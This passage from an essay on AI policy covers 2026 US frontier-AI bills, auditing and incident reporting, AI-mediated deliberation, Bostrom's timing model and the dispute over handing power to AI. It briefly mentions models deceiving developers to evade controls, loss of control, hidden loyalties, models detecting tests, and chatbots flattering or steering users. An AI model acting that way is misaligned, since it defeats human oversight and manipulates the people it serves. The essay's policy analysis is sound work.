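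One event this autumn does partly fit his prediction. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. So a company that warns of catastrophe proposed rules that would suit it. This looks more like regulatory capture than the emergency rule Robb feared, though a president can also control one agency more easily than several.

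Many safety advocates answer that they want limits on both companies and the federal government. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to pass stronger laws. The signatories include groups that worry about extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute, and groups that campaign mainly about democracy and corporate power, such as Common Cause and Public Citizen. But apart from protecting state laws, the letter says little about how to stop the federal government from abusing the authority it would gain.

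They can also cite Robb's history as evidence against him. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and only one senator had voted against it. If Congress waits for an AI disaster, it will probably legislate just as quickly and with as little dissent. Rules written before a disaster can be narrower, because legislators have time to argue about who may use each power and when it expires.

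### Would it be safer to give everyone the best AI?

Robb's remedy is to spread AI widely. He would force companies to publish any model they trained without permission on material from the open internet. Anyone could then inspect it for dangers, and no government or company could deny it to its opponents.

Developers already publish the weights of some models. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting these open-weight models, and Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, organised an open letter opposing this. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within days but Anthropic did not, and he accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while seeking to ban whatever makes such models good. Both sides had commercial motives. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs open-weight models, while Anthropic, which has never released one, could lose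 customers to them.

Publishing a model's weights protects people from concentrated power less than it seems to, because a government with a million chips can run far more copies of the model than a citizen with one computer. But one copy might be enough to design a pathogen. The balance of benefit and risk is better in computer security, where a hospital's staff can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does.

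Publishing a model is also irreversible, unlike a restriction, which a government can later lift. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, no one can recall it, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Sharing the best models with legislatures and oversight bodies, as the Forethought researchers propose, is a safer way to spread power, because the companies would still run the models and could block requests for help making a bioweapon. But it works only while the companies and the government allow access, which would be in doubt during a coup.

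### How do the American proposals of autumn 2026 compare?

None of these four proposals is law. The Beyer-Jacobs bill is the SAFE AI Act. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a full draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Mark Kelly's plan appears in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar summarise the most restrictive of the four in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The fourth is the expert report for Governor Newsom, which Kornbluh describes alongside the others.

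| Proposal | How it would reduce AI risk | What would limit abuse of power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; tests before release or internal use; power to block a model | Due process for companies; liability to injured people; states can pass stronger laws |
| Kelly's framework | Official hazard levels within six months; federal examiners inside companies; independent tests of military AI | Examiners may look only at national security, and must stay out of content moderation and business decisions |
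| Sanders-Casar ban | Permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI until a regulator has rules in place | The ban covers AI that could overthrow the US government |
| Newsom's expert report | A shutdown switch that companies must prove works; continuous audits; state power to shut a model down | The president doesn't control California's officials; auditors are separate from the state |

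The SAFE AI Act does the most to reduce AI risk without a general ban. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, one official, whom the president can dismiss, would have the strongest power in the bill without most of the testing that should guide its use. Giving that power to an independent agency might not help much, because the Supreme Court now lets presidents fire the heads of most such agencies at will, as Kornbluh notes.

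She suggests writing specific duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying certain wastes unless the regulator set standards in time. Such a rule protects the public from an idle or captured regulator, since nobody has to decide to enforce it. It would be less useful against an administration that ignored the law.

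Kelly's restriction on what examiners may look at is a useful protection because, without it, a government could use safety inspections to press a company about what its chatbot says about the president. But the framework doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to block a release, and it doesn't give companies a way to appeal. Its tests for military AI cover safety and reliability, but it doesn't require checking whether a system would refuse an illegal order, which is the test that matters most for preventing a coup.

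The Sanders-Casar bill would reduce AI risk the most if it worked, and it would also create the most powerful regulator. Its central ban is on superintelligence, though Kornbluh describes it as a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A new Department of AI would have to approve advanced systems before anyone deployed them, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

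The bill's main weakness is its definition, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a fair criticism of the wording. If a prosecutor could plausibly charge every leading company, the government could choose to charge the ones it disliked. A narrower definition would avoid this, but might not cover a dangerous system.

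The Newsom report's main political advantage is that it comes from a state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models. If Washington stops enforcing its rules, or uses them to punish critics, the states can keep enforcing their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have removed this protection by overriding state AI laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

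### Which measures serve both aims?

Some safeguards would help whether the danger came from a reckless company, an AI system or a president. Evidence from other industries supports most of them, though its quality varies a lot.

The best evidence is about independent testing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment on 473 factories there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random half, paid those auditors from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

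The White House has given AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Gujarat's experience suggests that it also matters who picks and pays the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. But while the factory auditors in Gujarat had instruments that could measure smoke, the audits in a plan by OpenAI rely on methods that do not yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the tests are bad, even an honest auditor could make people feel safer than they are.

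Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests miss. In 1998 the United States approved a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. Trials had found a few cases of bowel obstruction among about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to distinguish from chance. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 more cases. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer then withdrew it. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho has urged Congress to supplement pre-release tests of AI with similar reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

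Reporting rules have to cover near misses, because a report that arrives after a catastrophe is too late. The FRONTIER Act would make companies report four kinds of event, three of which can occur without harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Aviation has a way to encourage honest reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation. Flying has become much safer since, though nobody can say how much the reports contributed. To limit political abuse, AI companies could send their reports to Congress and the states at the same time, so that one agency couldn't bury them.

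Whistleblowers can reveal what a company or government leaves out of its official reports, such as a hidden loyalty in a military model. In a study of fraud at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Legal protection would matter even more in a secret national AI project, where an engineer who spoke to a journalist could go to prison.

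Liability has a political advantage, because an injured person can sue even if the administration is friendly with the company. The evidence that it makes products safer is weaker. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers could not sue over their treatment. Doctors there provided about 5% less care to patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. So the threat of a lawsuit seems to have led to extra procedures without making patients healthier. AI companies might likewise add paperwork without improving safety, unless courts can tell which precautions work.

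Court review protects companies from political punishment, as Anthropic's partial success against the Pentagon shows, and it can also force a reluctant regulator to act. Its value depends on whom the judges hear from. The secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, although it made the government change some of the others. Judges reviewing an AI shutdown order would need to hear from the company too, in a closed courtroom if necessary. They would also need their own technical expert to tell them which side is right.

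## Could AI repair politics, or should it be given political decisions?

If human politics is itself a grave danger, slowing AI down is less safe than proposals to do so often assume, because governments will go on starting wars and closing clinics in the meantime. Scott Aaronson thinks AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. Someone who shares that hope and worries mainly about politics has a reason to want advanced AI sooner.

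There is some evidence that AI can help people reach political decisions together, but much less that governments would use it that way.

### Can AI help people find common ground?

The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

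In a typical session, five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counted those predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticized the winner in writing. The system used their criticisms to produce a revised version. Each question took about 15 minutes.

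In 75 other groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

The discussions also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points after mediation, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI. The machine's main advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds.

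The machine mostly avoided siding with the majority, which is one way a mediator could produce agreement. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. But the assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group is wrong about how many people seek asylum, the machine's summary may represent their views fairly but repeat the error.

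### What went wrong in later trials?

Later trials had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator picked the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. The trial had few groups, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The task also had a right answer, unlike most arguments about tax or immigration.

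*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is closer to politics. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, some people still dominated the discussion, and the AI measurably steered the groups. Participants preferred having it anyway, so a government that judged such a tool by user satisfaction would have missed these problems.

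*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes other failures. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, which makes people's opinions more extreme, and people see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. AI summaries of many comments under-represent minority views and can change with the order of the comments. People who let a chatbot form their opinions may get worse at reasoning for themselves.

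They still favour AI-supported deliberation, because a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members, while AI can sort and summarise thousands of contributions. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Enríquez in which people's positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to explain their own arguments, without adding any information. But they would keep AI out of formal decisions, and they prefer systems that find agreement among statements people wrote to systems that generate a consensus. The Habermas Machine generates consensus statements, so it is one of the riskier designs by that standard, although its participants can criticise and reject what it writes.

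*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that sceptics avoid doesn't represent the public, however well the software works.

### Would officials adopt a tool that constrains them?

Officials can ignore the public's advice even when nobody disputes how it was produced. In 2012, two-thirds of Icelandic voters supported basing a new constitution on a citizens' council's draft, but parliament never adopted it. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) writes that senior American decision-makers under both Trump and Biden showed little interest in proposals from citizens' deliberations. He also thinks AI's potential to support such deliberations is still largely unrealised.

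By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*), so the problem isn't that officials dislike it. Legislators usually decide which AI tools to buy, and they have more reason to buy one that saves them work by drafting a bill in an afternoon than one that creates a problem for them by showing that 70% of constituents oppose the bill.

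Citizens can sometimes use AI to check on politicians without needing permission. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives Rosie as an example of a good scenario, in which cheap AI lets ordinary people check what politicians say and spend. It also cites a study of about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge. But an ordinary internet search improved it about as much, and political dysfunction has persisted despite search engines.

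In Page's bad scenario, the state uses AI to check on citizens. Near the end of communist rule in East Germany, the secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could monitor every citizen individually at a fraction of the cost.

Page thinks the good scenario requires AI that serves each user's interests, with enough competition and transparency to stop companies from biasing it. A country with independent courts and a free press is more likely to meet those conditions, so AI might improve politics most where it already works fairly well. Ireland is a hopeful example of deliberation without AI. A citizens' assembly made a recommendation on abortion, and the government began a process that led to a referendum in 2018, in which voters approved the change. But Irish politicians had chosen to set up the assembly and to act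 on its advice.

### What does it cost to wait?

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, has made the most detailed case that delaying superintelligence would do harm. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured ageing could save most of them.

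His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

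(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19%. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have gone on to live for centuries. Someone who puts today's risk at 50% should wait about nine years. Someone who puts it at 10% shouldn't wait at all.

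The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that figure in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 6%, and the person who starts at a 10% risk should wait more than four years. The true rate would rise as the people now alive grow older, so this correction matters less for long delays.

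In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the real system. He says that none of this implies a particular policy. The models count only people already alive. In a preface to the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he notes that he left out the goal of minimising existential risk. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified if future generations count. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

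Most of the benefit in these models comes from curing ageing, so they give less support to someone whose main worry is politics. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all the deaths that Cavalcanti and colleagues project from the end of USAID funding, about 2.8 million a year. A year's delay would then mean as many expected deaths as 0.035 percentage points of extinction risk. If superintelligence would also end great-power war, the delay would add roughly another 0.017 points, based on Toby Ord's guess about that danger. A year of safety work would outweigh both if it cut the risk from AI by a tenth of a point. Even if political failures did ten times as much harm, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a little over half a point.

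Politics can also change during the wait. Bostrom points out that a patient might postpone surgery if a better surgeon is likely to become available. Four years might be enough for governments to hire engineers, pass liability laws and agree on inspections. But a governing party could also take over the courts in that time, and superintelligence would then arrive under a worse government than today's.

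Bostrom warns that exempting national security from the pause could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A delay is therefore worth much more if people have a plan for using the time and the officials who enforce it remain accountable.

### When does help become government?

A minister who reads an AI summary of 10,000 public comments hasn't given up any power. Letting AI decide how much the country spends on pensions would be very different. This table separates three arrangements that people often discuss together.

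| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses the aim? | How can people undo a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI summarises comments for a minister | The minister | The minister ignores it |
| Delegated task | AI approves routine benefit claims | The legislature that wrote the rules | A claimant appeals, or the legislature changes the rules |
| Governing power | AI decides who gets benefits and who pays for them | The AI, or whoever trained it | There may be no way |

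Democracies already delegate some important decisions to officials voters can't remove. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, but ministers still choose the inflation target. Voters who dislike the target can elect a government that will change it. A similar arrangement could work for AI if elected politicians set its goal and could take the task back.

Whoever writes the rules for a task delegated to AI can make a large political decision without appearing to. Schneier and Sanders describe a programme in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for wasteful treatment. They point out that the government could instead have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster. They argue that AI strengthens whoever uses it, so democracies should use it to spread power.

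An AI system that only gives advice can also end up making the decisions. An official who had to approve 400 recommendations a day could give little thought to each, so the approval would mean very little. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance or politics within five to 20 years. People could then still have the legal right to overrule an AI system without knowing when to use it.

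### What was the November 2026 dispute about?

In late November, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should hand over power to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited anonymous sources in reporting for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once cars drive more safely than people do.

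Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at competing companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

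Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control as marketing while building the same kind of products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

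The distinction between governing and completing a task is a good one, and most of the remarks Mills quoted are about tasks. But one of them, from a 2024 essay by Amodei, suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, perhaps using human values. This is harder to classify, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei presented it as one possible future economy, not as a recommendation.

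Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He said at Harvard that "it is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by AI, but saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more. The belief that people won't be able to prevent a handover gives no reason to think that AI would govern well.

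### Do people trust AI more than politicians?

Surveys have found surprisingly high support for giving AI some political power, but the level of support depends on the question. In 2019, IE University in Madrid found that about a quarter of Europeans would let AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI system. It found that 51% of Europeans and 75% of respondents in China were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against.

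European opinion probably didn't change that much in two years. The 2021 question combined having fewer politicians with using more AI, and some respondents may have wanted only the first. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. They are better evidence of frustration with parliaments than of confidence in AI.

Even if a clear majority trusted chatbots more than their representatives, that would not show that AI should be given political decisions. People can reasonably trust a chatbot more than their representative to give an honest answer about tax law and still want to be able to vote out whoever sets taxes.

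### Does the case for handing over power hold up?

The comparison with self-driving cars works for some government tasks. If an AI system predicts floods more accurately than officials do, a city should probably let it trigger the evacuation alarm, because everybody agrees on the goal and the city can count the false alarms. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Much of politics is about choosing goals, and an AI system's safety record can't settle whether a country should spend more on pensions or on schools.

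Accountability is another difficulty. Voters can remove a minister, and courts can make a minister explain a decision, but punishment and embarrassment have little effect on a software system, so a person would have to answer for what it does. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years even though identifiable officials were responsible for it and the courts could review it. It might have lasted longer if the government had been able to say that a machine was responsible for the decision.

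A handover could also be hard to reverse. Even if a law gave AI a power for only two years and required a new vote to extend it, the department might by then have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and their skills would take years to replace. If the AI also controlled the police or the army, a vote to take the power back might have no effect. Human politics often goes badly wrong, but voters in Poland were able to remove a government after eight years of democratic backsliding.

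Superintelligence might eventually make much better decisions than any parliament, even by the voters' own standards. People would need to be able to check this before giving it power they couldn't take back. They can't yet, because models can tell when they may be in a test and nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems. In the meantime, using AI for advice and reversible tasks would offer many of the benefits and provide some evidence about whether to trust it with more.

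The most attractive argument for giving AI power is that nobody can bribe it, but people can still bribe the officials who build it, write its rules and choose its data. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Rama remained legally responsible for it. That December, a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest, in an investigation into allegations of rigged tenders. The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella.
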